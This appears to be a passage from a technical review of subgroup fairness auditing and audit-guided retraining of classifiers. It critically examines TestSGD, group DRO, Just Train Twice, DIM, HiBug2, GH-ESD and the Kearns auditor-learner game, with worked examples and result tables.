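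The new labels add no information about the people concerned, because nobody knows the true outcome for an artificial defendant or law student and the label has to come from the biased network. For Law School, TestSGD adds generated Black men whom the network already predicts will pass. If the network wrongly predicts that a real student will fail, an altered copy of him enters the new data only if a small change to his record reverses the prediction. Adding these samples therefore changes how common each label is within the subgroup, but does little to help the network distinguish people who deserve different labels.

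### What changed in the eight networks

All the results are averages of three runs. "Rate" is the share of cases that received the prediction named in the second column.

| Network and subgroup | Prediction | Subgroup's rate | Everyone else's rate | Score | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income: white or Asian–Pacific Islander men aged 40–79 | High income | 29.9% → 18.9% | 9.7% → 8.8% | 20.2% → 10.1% | 86.1% → 86.2% |
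| Bank Marketing: clients aged 10–89 | Takes out deposit | 3.3% → 6.9% | 41.5% → 12.3% | 38.2% → 5.4% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| German Credit: women aged 60–69 | Good credit | 72.5% → 45.9% | 50.6% → 53.2% | 21.9% → 7.3% | 100% → 100% |
| COMPAS: men aged 40 or over, Hispanic or other race | High risk | 20.7% → 80.9% | 83.1% → 85.1% | 62.4% → 4.2% | 79.0% → 78.5% |
| Law School: Black men | Passes bar exam | 84.5% → 92.3% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 15.0% → 7.5% | 95.2% → 95.1% |
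| Crime: communities at most 80% white, with at least 40% of women divorced | High violent crime | 83.8% → 90.6% | 23.2% → 39.2% | 60.7% → 51.4% | 93.9% → 98.1% |
| Wikipedia: comments with "gay" and "taoist" | Toxic | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.5% → 8.0% | 6.5% → 0.4% | 93.9% → 95.5% |
| IMDB: reviews with "european" and "young" | Positive | 56.0% → 43.7% | 49.4% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 3.3% | 86.7% → 84% |

(In their text, Zhang and Wang give 57.7% as the starting score for COMPAS, but the 62.4% in their table matches the underlying rates.)

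The clearest improvement is on the Law School dataset. Of every 1,000 Black men, the retrained network predicts that 923 will pass, up from 845 before retraining, and the rate for everyone else also rose slightly. If a law school used these predictions to choose students, more Black men would benefit and no other group would lose. Zhang and Wang don't report accuracy for the subgroup, so it is unknown whether the additional predictions are correct. They also describe the subgroup inconsistently, since their search results list the same two starting rates for a subgroup of Asian or Black men.

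The score fell furthest on COMPAS, but retraining left the men in the subgroup much worse off. The original network labelled 207 of every 1,000 of these men high risk, and the retrained network labelled 809. The rate for other defendants also rose, from 831 to 851 per 1,000, so neither group benefited from the smaller gap. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off is called levelling down.

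Zhang and Wang describe the original predictions as severe discrimination against these men, but the network was treating them far more leniently than others. The mistake seems to come from their convention that "True" is the favourable label in every dataset, since on COMPAS "True" means high risk. *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) lists "no recidivism" as the favourable label for the same dataset.

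The original network may have underestimated these men's risk, in which case the new labels could be more accurate. The score doesn't show whether they are, because it ignores true outcomes, and overall accuracy shows little about such a small subgroup. If the subgroup is 5% of the data, raising its rate by 60 points changes about 3% of all predictions. Accuracy would fall by only about three points even if all of those changes were wrong, and it actually fell by half a point. Zhou and colleagues argue that demographic parity is the wrong measure for COMPAS because recorded rates of reoffending differ between groups. The tool's maker put them at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

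On Census Income, the gap halved because the network predicted high incomes for fewer of the older men. The rate for everyone else also fell, by 0.9 points. If a lender approved loans based on these predictions, both groups would receive fewer loans, and the women and younger men whom an auditor might hope to help would be slightly worse off.

Retraining overcorrected the bias on German Credit. Women in their sixties began 21.9 points ahead of other applicants and ended 7.3 points behind, while other applicants gained 2.6 points. Because the score is unsigned, this reversal appears as a fall from 21.9% to 7.3%, which looks like a partial success.

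On Crime, retraining moved the subgroup's rate in the wrong direction. The network already labelled 83.8% of these communities as high in violent crime, so the added samples should all have had the opposite label, but the rate rose to 90.6%. The gap between the subgroup and other communities narrowed only because the rate for the others rose even more. Zhang and Wang put the weak result down to the dataset having over 100 attributes, and say the network would need far more additional data. This could explain a small effect, but not why the subgroup's rate rose.

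The subgroup found in Bank Marketing may not have been worth correcting. It contains clients aged 10 to 89, so the comparison group is people of 90 or over. That group can be tiny because the 5% minimum applies only to the subgroup. About nine-tenths of the fall in the score came from fewer positive predictions for people in the comparison group. The rate of positive predictions for all other clients roughly doubled. With more than 45,000 clients, this means the network predicts that some 1,600 more people will take out a deposit. Since accuracy fell by a point, more of the changed predictions were probably wrong than right. Being on a bank's list of likely customers also isn't an obvious benefit. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the age gap may have legitimate causes and leave it to human experts to decide whether it is discrimination.

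In both text networks, correcting for a narrow subgroup affected many more cases outside it. On Wikipedia, comments that contained both "gay" and "taoist" became less likely to be labeled toxic, which helps people who write about those subjects. But the share of all other comments labeled toxic rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, or about 1,500 more toxic labels per 100,000 comments. Some of these may be correct, since overall accuracy rose. On IMDB, the network became less likely to rate any review as positive, and accuracy fell by more than two points.

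### Whether the accuracy figures apply to new people

Zhang and Wang conclude that retraining reduced discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) likewise called the drop "negligible" in the journal version, also titled *TESTSGD*. The claim is useful only if they measured accuracy on held-out data, which the network had not seen in training. Zhang and Wang mention no such data in describing their experiments, and their figures suggest that they used little or none.

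The strongest sign is the 100% accuracy on German Credit. Credit decisions depend on much that an application form leaves out, so a perfect score on new applicants is implausible. *First-See-Then-Design* reports what happens when researchers do separate the data. In *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a small network trained on German Credit reached 98% accuracy on its training data and 72% on test data. Zhang and Sun set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and trained networks of similar depth to Zhang and Wang's. They reported lower accuracy on all four datasets that the two studies share:

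| Dataset | Zhang and Wang, no stated split | Zhang and Sun, 30% held out |
|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| Bank Marketing | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| German Credit | 100% | 63.3% |
| COMPAS | 79.0% | 72.7% |

The rise on Crime, from 93.9% to 98.1%, also seems to have been measured on training data. The dataset has almost 2,000 communities, so the correction added at most about 200 artificial ones, labelled by the network itself. These are unlikely to have made the network much better at predicting crime in new communities, but further training could easily have helped it memorise its training data.

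If accuracy on German Credit was 100% both before and after retraining, the network gave every record in the accuracy test the same label both times. If that test used the training data, no real woman in her sixties in those records received a different prediction, and the fall from 72.5% to 45.9% happened entirely among the altered copies.

### What a re-audit would have needed

After retraining, Zhang and Wang measured the score only for the subgroup they had corrected. Their measurement also favoured the correction, because TestSGD generated the test samples in the same way and from the same real records as the extra training samples. The network had therefore already trained on people very similar to those in the test. Zhang and Wang also chose the number of extra samples partly by looking for the lowest score. A fairer test would use real members of the subgroup whose records were not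 used in training or in choosing the number of extra samples.

A second full search would have been quick on two of the datasets. The first took about 15 minutes on COMPAS and 18 seconds on Law School, but over eight hours on Crime and 19 hours on IMDB. Without a second search, we can't know whether the retrained COMPAS network has a different worst subgroup, or how large that subgroup's gap is. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a network retrained on the same number of samples from randomly chosen subgroups. That comparison would show how much of the change came from the audit's choice of subgroup and how much from further training on additional data.

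Zhang and Sun's results suggest that new disparities are a real possibility. They applied nine established methods of improving fairness to ten combinations of network and protected attribute. Several of the methods retrain the network and others adjust its predictions afterwards, though none is TestSGD's. In 18 of the 90 cases, the method widened the gap it was supposed to reduce. A method could also help on one attribute and do harm on another. On the census data, adjusting the predictions towards equalized odds improved fairness by around 4% for gender but worsened it by 20% for race.

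## Reweighting and adding training data for discovered subgroups

TestSGD adds artificial people to the training data and takes their labels from the biased network. Most other forms of audit-guided retraining use real examples with their original labels and change how much weight each group has in training. The developer therefore has to know which group each training example belongs to. This is easy in tabular data, where explicit rules define the groups, but a cluster of photographs has no such rule, so image methods need an extra step to recognise more members of the group.

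### From group labels to training

Suppose an audit divides the n training examples into m non-overlapping groups, where group g has n_g examples and an average loss of L_g. Search tools often return overlapping subgroups, such as African-Americans and African-American men, so the developer may first have to split or merge them.

Balanced resampling gives every group the same number of examples. One version, subsampling, randomly discards examples from the larger groups until each is as small as the smallest:

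examples kept = m × n_min

Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and the smallest has 56 images. Subsampling every group to that size would keep 224 of the 4,795 images and discard 95% of the data. Oversampling keeps every image and draws each one with probability 1 / (m × n_g), where m is the number of groups and n_g is the number of images in that image's group, so the network trains on the rare images many times.

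A group-weighted loss also keeps every example, but multiplies its loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups:

weighted loss = (1/n) Σ w_g × (loss of each example), with w_g = n / (m × n_g)

The sum over groups is (1/m) Σ L_g, so each group has equal weight whatever its size. A waterbird on land counts 21.4 times as much as in ordinary training, and its group's share of the total weight rises from 1.2% to 25%.

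Resampling and weighting are both meant to balance the groups, but they can produce different results in large networks. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compares them on CelebA. A network large enough to fit all its training data, trained on a subsample, misclassified 15.1% of its worst group. A smaller network trained with weights misclassified 25.6%, although the two had almost the same average error. Enlarging the network reduced worst-group error with subsampling but increased it with weighting. Weighting probably works less well in large networks because they can drive the loss on every training example so close to zero that multiplying it by 21 makes little difference.

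*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that simple balancing methods matched the worst-group accuracy of more elaborate ones, trained faster and had no extra settings to choose. However, these methods depend only on group size, so they won't give more weight to a subgroup that has plenty of examples, even if the network does badly on it.

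Group DRO responds to the loss instead. Its objective is to minimise the largest L_g. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and updates it after every training step:

new q_g = q_g × exp(η × L_g) / Σ_h [q_h × exp(η × L_h)]

Here η is a step size that controls how quickly the weights move, and the sum in the denominator makes them add up to 1. The network then adjusts its parameters to lower Σ q_g × L_g. With two groups, equal starting weights and η = 0.5, two updates look like this:

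| | Group 1 (loss 0.2) | Group 2 (loss 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multiply by exp(0.5 × loss) | 0.50 × 1.105 = 0.553 | 0.50 × 1.649 = 0.824 |
| Divide by the sum, 1.377 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Multiply again | 0.444 | 0.987 |
| Divide by the sum, 1.431 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The example holds the losses fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In real training, the second group's loss should fall as its weight grows. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal, and weight shifts back toward the first group if its loss becomes larger.

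Group DRO has the same weakness as weighting if the network fits its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. They tried two remedies: a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, and stopping training early.

| Training on CelebA | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
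|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference. Both remedies kept the network from fitting every image, so it had to lose accuracy on some of them. Ordinary training lost it on blond men, while group DRO lost a little on everyone else. Without group DRO, the remedies made results worse for the smallest group, so a developer who adopts only the remedies could harm that group.

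Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This adds about C/7 for a group of 56 and C/55 for a group of 3,000, which gives the smaller group more weight in training than its loss alone would.

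### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods can retrain the whole network, but that may be unnecessary. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns an image x into a list of features z, and a final layer, which combines the features into a score for each class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a method called Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR, that freezes the encoder and trains a new final layer on a small, group-balanced dataset B:

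choose W and b to minimise (1/|B|) Σ loss(W z_i + b, y_i)

where y_i is the correct label of example i, and W and b are the final layer's parameters. The argument for DFR is that ordinary training already produces useful features for both the bird and the background, and the final layer merely relies too much on the background. If the groups in B are balanced, the background no longer predicts the label, and the new layer has no reason to use it. For a common image network with 2,048 features and two classes, the final layer has 4,098 parameters out of more than 20 million, so training it takes little time.

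DFR can't correct a network whose encoder never learned the relevant feature. If a face model's encoder produces nearly the same features for two different expressions on dark-skinned faces, no final layer can separate them. As *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, the method also needs a small, balanced dataset in which the spurious correlation is absent, and assembling one usually requires group labels.

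### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example by group can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid it by treating the first model's mistakes as the group to upweight. They train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set E. Then they train a second network with this loss:

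λ × Σ (losses of examples in E) + Σ (losses of all other examples)

If λ is 50, the second network trains on each misclassified example 50 times per pass and on every other example once. The first training run has to be short, because a fully trained network might make no mistakes on its training data, which would leave the error set E empty.

The table compares Just Train Twice with ordinary training and with group DRO, which used group labels for all the training data. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy in brackets. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which identities the comment mentions.

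| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Liu and colleagues report that on CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO, which makes the method's result on that dataset less impressive than it looks. The dataset's 16 groups also overlap, which group DRO isn't designed for, so they merged the groups into four based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity.

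The error set is a crude substitute for an audit. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of its roughly 257 images. Some of the other images were useful, since removing the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But when Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86%. The result therefore depended on how many images came from each group, not on which ones the first network had misclassified. This is encouraging for audit-guided retraining, because an audit that describes a group correctly gives the developer all of its members, including those the network classified correctly.

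### Why the settings still depend on group labels

Just Train Twice has several settings, including the length of the first run, the size of λ and the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Liu and colleagues chose them by testing candidate networks on a separate validation set with group labels and keeping the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. When they selected for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The 40.6% is about what Sagawa and colleagues got on CelebA from ordinary training.

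The settings that give the best average accuracy often work badly for a small group. Choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker regularization penalty, the conditions under which group DRO also failed. Learning from Failure, another method that needs no group labels in training, did even worse. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 77.2% with settings chosen for the worst group and 24.4% with settings chosen for the average. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

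A small labelled set may be enough for choosing settings. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, a tenth of the original set, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. An auditor who has measured accuracy by group already has such labels, so developers could use the audit data for this, but they would then need fresh data for the re-audit.

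### Finding groups in images

Image researchers usually call a biased subgroup an "error slice" and the search for one "slice discovery". Many tools cluster images on which the model does badly and then look for a description of each cluster. One of them, Domino, works in the feature space of CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space so that a photograph of a dog is near the words "a photo of a dog". Other tools tag every image and then search the tags, much as Fairpriori searches a table.

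Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, make the usual trade-off explicit. Their audit-only method gives each image a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ w_i × loss_i + λ Σ Σ w_i × w_j × q_ij

where q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first term favours images with a high loss, and the second favours images that resemble each other. A limit on the sum of the weights stops the method from choosing everything. On a benchmark with known biased subgroups, 47% to 61% of the ten images it ranked highest belonged to the right subgroup, depending on the type of problem. Domino's range was 36% to 53%.

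Another audit-only method, CB-SLICE, works only on networks that first predict concepts a person can name, such as "blond hair", and then predict the class from those concepts. It can therefore group mistakes by the concepts behind them. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested it on networks that classify CelebA faces by sex and are known to do poorly on blond men and on women in heavy make-up. Depending on how they trained the network, 84% or 92% of the ten most typical images belonged to the right group, compared with 63% to 64% for Domino. They leave correcting the model to future work.

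Scores like these depend heavily on the audit data. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a perfect score for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 53% on an ordinary network. The scores probably differ partly because the official validation set lacks the spurious correlation of the training data, so waterbirds on land are much more common in it. Konforti and colleagues replaced that set with images drawn from the training data, which is closer to what an auditor would have if nobody knew about the problem in advance.

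### DIM, from discovery to retraining

*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the subgroups it finds to retrain the network. Its method, DIM (decomposition, interpretation and mitigation), looks for several subgroups in each class at once, because correcting one bias can make another worse.

DIM starts by turning each image of a class into a list of CLIP features, x. It also records how the audited network handled that image throughout training: whether the answer was right, the network's raw score and the loss after each pass. These records, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues call training dynamics, form a second list, z. A statistical method called partial least squares then finds one direction in each space, w and h, both of length 1, that maximise the average of

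(w · x) × (h · z)

A large value means that images far along w also have a distinctive training record, so the direction reflects a difference in how the network treats images, not just a visible difference. DIM then subtracts what this pair of directions explains and repeats the search on the remainder to find each further subgroup. It assigns each held-out image to the direction on which the image scores highest, measures the network's accuracy in each resulting subgroup, and treats the least accurate as biased.

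To describe a subgroup, DIM adds the subgroup's direction to the CLIP features of a phrase such as "a photo of aquatic mammals". It then retrieves the closest images and captions from a large public collection, and ChatGPT summarises the captions. A person can then check whether the subgroup makes sense before retraining.

DIM can correct bias in two ways. If the developer has a pool of extra images, DIM adds those that score highest on the biased subgroups to the training data. If not, it labels the existing training images by subgroup and passes the labels to group DRO or a similar method. An image can belong partly to more than one subgroup. For example, if it belongs 70% to a subgroup with weight 0.6 and 30% to one with weight 0.4, its loss has a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54.

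The main test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained the network on the broad classes and hid the narrow ones, which served as the true subgroups. In "aquatic mammals", for example, the network's accuracy was 54.6% overall but 34% on beavers and 37% on whales. They ran a second test on Breeds, a dataset with 13 broad classes of ten narrower ones each. The results are averages across classes:

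| Method | CIFAR-100, worst subgroup | CIFAR-100, overall | Breeds, worst subgroup | Breeds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.8% | 44.4% | 52.4% | 72.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.9% | 48.5% | 64.7% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO, Domino's subgroups | 25.9% | 47.2% | 65.2% | 78.3% |
| Group DRO, DIM's subgroups | 27.2% | 48.3% | 66.8% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO, DIM's partial labels | 27.2% | 49.8% | 69.4% | 82.5% |
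| Extra images chosen by an older method | 33.7% | 53.1% | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Extra images chosen by DIM | 35.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% | 89.7% |

Adding images helped far more than reweighting existing ones. On CIFAR-100, group DRO with DIM's subgroups beat Just Train Twice, which needs no subgroup discovery, by only 0.3 points on the worst subgroup. Adding images chosen by DIM raised accuracy on that subgroup by 10.8 points over ordinary training. Images chosen by the older method, which finds a single direction of failure per class, raised it by 8.9 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on DIM's more detailed search. The experiment didn't test the same number of randomly chosen images, so some of the gain may not depend on any search.

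DIM's discovery step is also fairly inaccurate. It correctly identified 57.5% of the biased subgroups on CIFAR-100, compared with 35.0% for Domino and 40% expected from picking two of the five subgroups in each class at random. DIM defines a biased subgroup as one with below-median accuracy in its class, so it will report two out of five even if the differences are trivial. An auditor would need to add a minimum accuracy gap.

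Each narrow class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, so the network's trouble with beavers can't come from having fewer images of beavers than of dolphins. Balancing the groups by size would change nothing. This suggests that some subgroups are harder to learn and may need more than an equal share of the data.

### HiBug2 and the value of a random baseline

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) includes the comparison with random images that DIM lacks. HiBug2 asks a GPT model to propose attributes that might cause mistakes, such as background clutter or whether something hides part of the object, and to tag every image. It then searches combinations of up to three tags, dropping any with fewer than ten images. To correct the model, it tags a pool of new images and adds images from it to the training data, starting with those that match the weakest subgroups.

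Chen, Zhao and Xu tested this on three tasks. One network told apart five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. Another located the joints of people in a private industrial dataset, and a third detected cars and pedestrians in street scenes. They measured each on separate test images and averaged five runs. The scores are accuracy for the bears and average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, for the other two:

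| Training data | Bears | Human poses | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Plus random images | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| Plus images chosen by the earlier HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| Plus images chosen by HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |
| Number of extra images | 500 | 1,240 | 500 |

Adding random images produced 63% of HiBug2's gain on the bear task, 41% on human poses, and only about 13% on cars and pedestrians. Targeted data was better in all three tasks, but without the random baseline a reader would have credited the audit with the whole improvement. A fair comparison would also count the work of tagging the pool, which random selection avoids.

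The results cover only overall performance, so they don't show whether the weakest subgroups improved or any gap closed. The search may also have flagged many subgroups by chance. It found 1,086 in which the bear network's accuracy was more than 20 points below average. Even if the true accuracy is 78% everywhere, a group of ten images has about a 5% chance of falling that low, and the search examines many small groups. Adding images for subgroups flagged by chance isn't necessarily harmful, since it works much like random selection, but it reduces the advantage of targeting weak subgroups.

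### GH-ESD with group DRO and last-layer retraining

GH-ESD, a method from Apple, looks for failures among individual objects in an image. It uses a language model to generate hypotheses in plain words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It then asks a second model that takes both images and text whether each object fits the hypothesis. GH-ESD converts the second model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the hypothesis if errors become more common as that number rises.

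Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the bicycle hypothesis to retrain an object detector on 3,252 photographs containing 7,113 bicycles. The baseline was the same detector with ordinary further training on the same photographs. They averaged three runs:

| Detector | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.20 | 39.33 |
| Ordinary further training | 28.58 | 41.14 |
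| Group DRO with GH-ESD's subgroup | 33.59 | 47.09 |

The five-point gain over ordinary further training is large, but it can't all be credited to the discovered subgroup. The group DRO version used a learning rate five times higher than the baseline, so each step changed the network more. The step size for the group weights, η, was only 0.00001, and training takes about 2,000 steps (ten passes through the data with 16 images per step). Even if one group's loss had been a full point higher than another's throughout, its weight would have ended only 2% higher. So the weights stayed almost equal, and the method behaved like a fixed group-weighted loss.

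The grouping itself could also have improved bicycle detection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made separate groups for each type of object and split each group by whether the photograph probably showed a partly hidden bicycle. Bicycles therefore counted as much as people or cars, regardless of how many of each there were. A test with the same learning rate and a randomly chosen subgroup would show how much the audit contributed. The scores are also for all bicycles, so they don't show how well the detector did on partly hidden ones.

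Their other experiment retrained only the last layer, on Waterbirds and on CelebA's blond-hair task. They gave each image a score for how closely it matched any discovered subgroup, then trained the final layer on the highest- and lowest-scoring images. Domino and another tool, FACTS, went through the same procedure. LADDER, a tool that uses a language model to describe failures, kept its own, which trains a separate classifier for each subgroup and combines their predictions. Worst-group accuracy over ten runs was:

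| Discovery method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 87.8% ± 1.5 |
| Domino | 89.8% ± 2.2 | 82.7% ± 0.2 |
| FACTS | 88.9% ± 2.8 | 60.0% ± 1.1 |
| GH-ESD | 90.4% ± 1.7 | 88.2% ± 0.4 |

On Waterbirds, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. GH-ESD also had a hint, because its prompt to the language model described how the dataset's makers had cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto different backgrounds. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information.

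The difference between the methods is clearer on CelebA. Domino and FACTS scored the same at finding the biased subgroups, with 90% of their ten highest-ranked images in the right group, yet worst-group accuracy after retraining was 82.7% with one and 60.0% with the other. An auditor can see what a subgroup looks like from ten images, but retraining uses many more, so a tool that is good enough for an audit report may still work poorly for retraining if it makes errors further down the ranking.

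### Which tests concern people

Much of this evidence comes from datasets of birds, bears and bicycles. These experiments test whether a method can raise accuracy on a group on which the model performs poorly, but not whether it makes a model fairer to people.

| Test | Groups | Protected attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | Sex and hair colour | Yes, sex |
| CelebA, attractiveness | Sex or age, with the label | Yes |
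| CivilComments | Identities mentioned in a comment | Yes, but of people mentioned, not authors |
| Human poses; cars and pedestrians | Visual tags such as posture and clothing | None tested |
| CIFAR-100 and Breeds | Narrow classes within broad ones | None tested |
| Waterbirds, bears, bicycles | Backgrounds, appearance, hidden objects | No |
| MultiNLI | Negation words and sentence relations | No |

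(CIFAR-100 does have a "people" class, made up of babies, boys, girls, men and women, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues average it with the other 19.)

The blond-hair task involves a protected attribute, but its result is worst-group accuracy. Hwang (2026) measured the gap between men and women directly in *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*. The network predicts whether a face in CelebA is labelled attractive. It has four small sub-networks and a gate that sets how much each contributes to a prediction. Hwang used the group-weighted loss described above, weighting each combination of sex and label in inverse proportion to its size. To measure fairness, Hwang calculated the difference in accuracy between men and women separately for faces labelled attractive and unattractive, then averaged the two.

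Weighting cut this gap from 13.3 points to 4.2, while overall accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.6%. Adding a term that encouraged the gate to use all four sub-networks left the gap nearly unchanged at 4.1 points and raised accuracy to 80.0%. With age in place of sex, the full method reduced the gap from 22.4 points to 8.3 and accuracy from 81.1% to 79.8%. Hwang chose sex and age in advance, without an audit, but an audit that flagged either one could have led to the same correction.

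Hwang doesn't report accuracy for each group, so it's unclear how much the gap shrank because the network got worse for the group it had served better. Overall accuracy fell, so at least one combination of sex and label did worse than before. The method of choosing the final model may have contributed to this drop. Hwang used a score meant to weight fairness and accuracy equally, but the published scores combine a gap in percentage points with accuracy as a fraction of 1. A one-point change in the gap therefore counts 200 times as much as a one-point change in accuracy. The labels are also a problem, because they record opinions about who is attractive. A smaller gap means that the network reproduces those opinions about equally well for men and women, even if the opinions are biased.

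## Alternating between an auditor and a learner

TestSGD and DIM search for biased subgroups once and correct the network once, so neither would detect a new gap that the correction created. Other methods audit during training, searching again after every correction and stopping when they find no large violation.

### The game

Kearns and colleagues describe the process as a game between two algorithms. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner trains classifiers that make few errors while keeping violations within a limit. A subgroup's violation is the share of people who are both in the subgroup and truly negative, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. For blue men in the blue-and-green example, it is 1/8 × 1/2, or 1/16.

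A single limit therefore allows wider gaps in smaller groups. With a limit of 0.005, these are the largest gaps that would pass:

| Truly negative members, as a share of everyone | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | Any gap |

In a dataset of a million people, 0.5% is 5,000, and the limit would give them no protection.

The version that Kearns and colleagues tested is called FairFictPlay, and they released it in a software package called GerryFair. It works like this:

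1. The learner starts with any classifier, such as one from ordinary training.
2. The auditor averages the decisions of all the classifiers so far and finds the subgroup with the largest violation. If the violation is over the limit, the auditor puts a penalty on that subgroup.
3. The learner trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus the average of all the penalties so far.
4. The two algorithms repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds. The final model picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision.

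Group DRO also shifts weight toward the worst-off group, but it needs a fixed list of groups, whereas this auditor can identify a new group in every round.

The penalty changes how much each mistake counts. Suppose blue men have too many false positives and the average penalty on them is w. Wrongly labelling a blue man positive now has a weight of 1 + 0.75w, compared with 1 for an ordinary mistake, and wrongly labelling anyone else positive has a weight of 1 − 0.25w. If w is 2, these weights are 2.5 and 0.5. If w is above 4, the weight for everyone else is negative, so the learner gains by wrongly labelling more of them positive. This can happen because Kearns and colleagues allow penalties of up to 10. If a positive label is harmful, the learner can therefore meet the limit by levelling down.

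The final model mixes classifiers because a mixture can be fair even when none of its parts is. For example, one classifier might accept only blue men and green women, and another only green men and blue women. Choosing between them at random gives all four subgroups a false positive rate of 50%. But two applicants with identical records can then get different decisions. The developer also has to keep the classifiers from every round, which would take a lot of storage if they were large neural networks.

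Kearns and colleagues proved that a more elaborate version of the game gets close to the lowest error possible within the limit, and that the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially. But for 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 66 billion rounds. FairFictPlay is simpler and faster in each round, though its proof shows only that it converges eventually. Both proofs assume that the learner and the auditor always find the best answer, which no practical algorithm can guarantee.

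### Why the auditor's search is hard

Searching for a violation is a prediction problem. The auditor takes only the truly negative people and tries to predict the classifier's decisions from their protected attributes. If the classifier treats every subgroup alike, the attributes won't help. In the blue-and-green example they do help, because a rule that predicts "yes" for blue men and "no" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

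Kearns and colleagues proved that the connection holds in both directions. When the violation is measured only among these people and the classifier labels half of them positive, a subgroup with violation v gives a rule that predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least 50% + v. Under the same conditions, a rule with an accuracy of 50% + v gives a subgroup with a violation of at least v/2. That subgroup is either the people the rule picks out or everyone else.

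Weak agnostic learning is the task of finding a rule that beats guessing, whenever one exists, without assuming that the labels follow any pattern. The task is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, such as "female and under 25" or a weighted sum of attributes above a cut-off, and auditing is equally hard. The proof also means that ordinary learning methods, which often succeed on real data despite the worst case, can work as auditors. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression. Such an auditor can miss the largest violation, so the violation it finds is only a lower bound on the largest, and the game may end with a worse one still in place.

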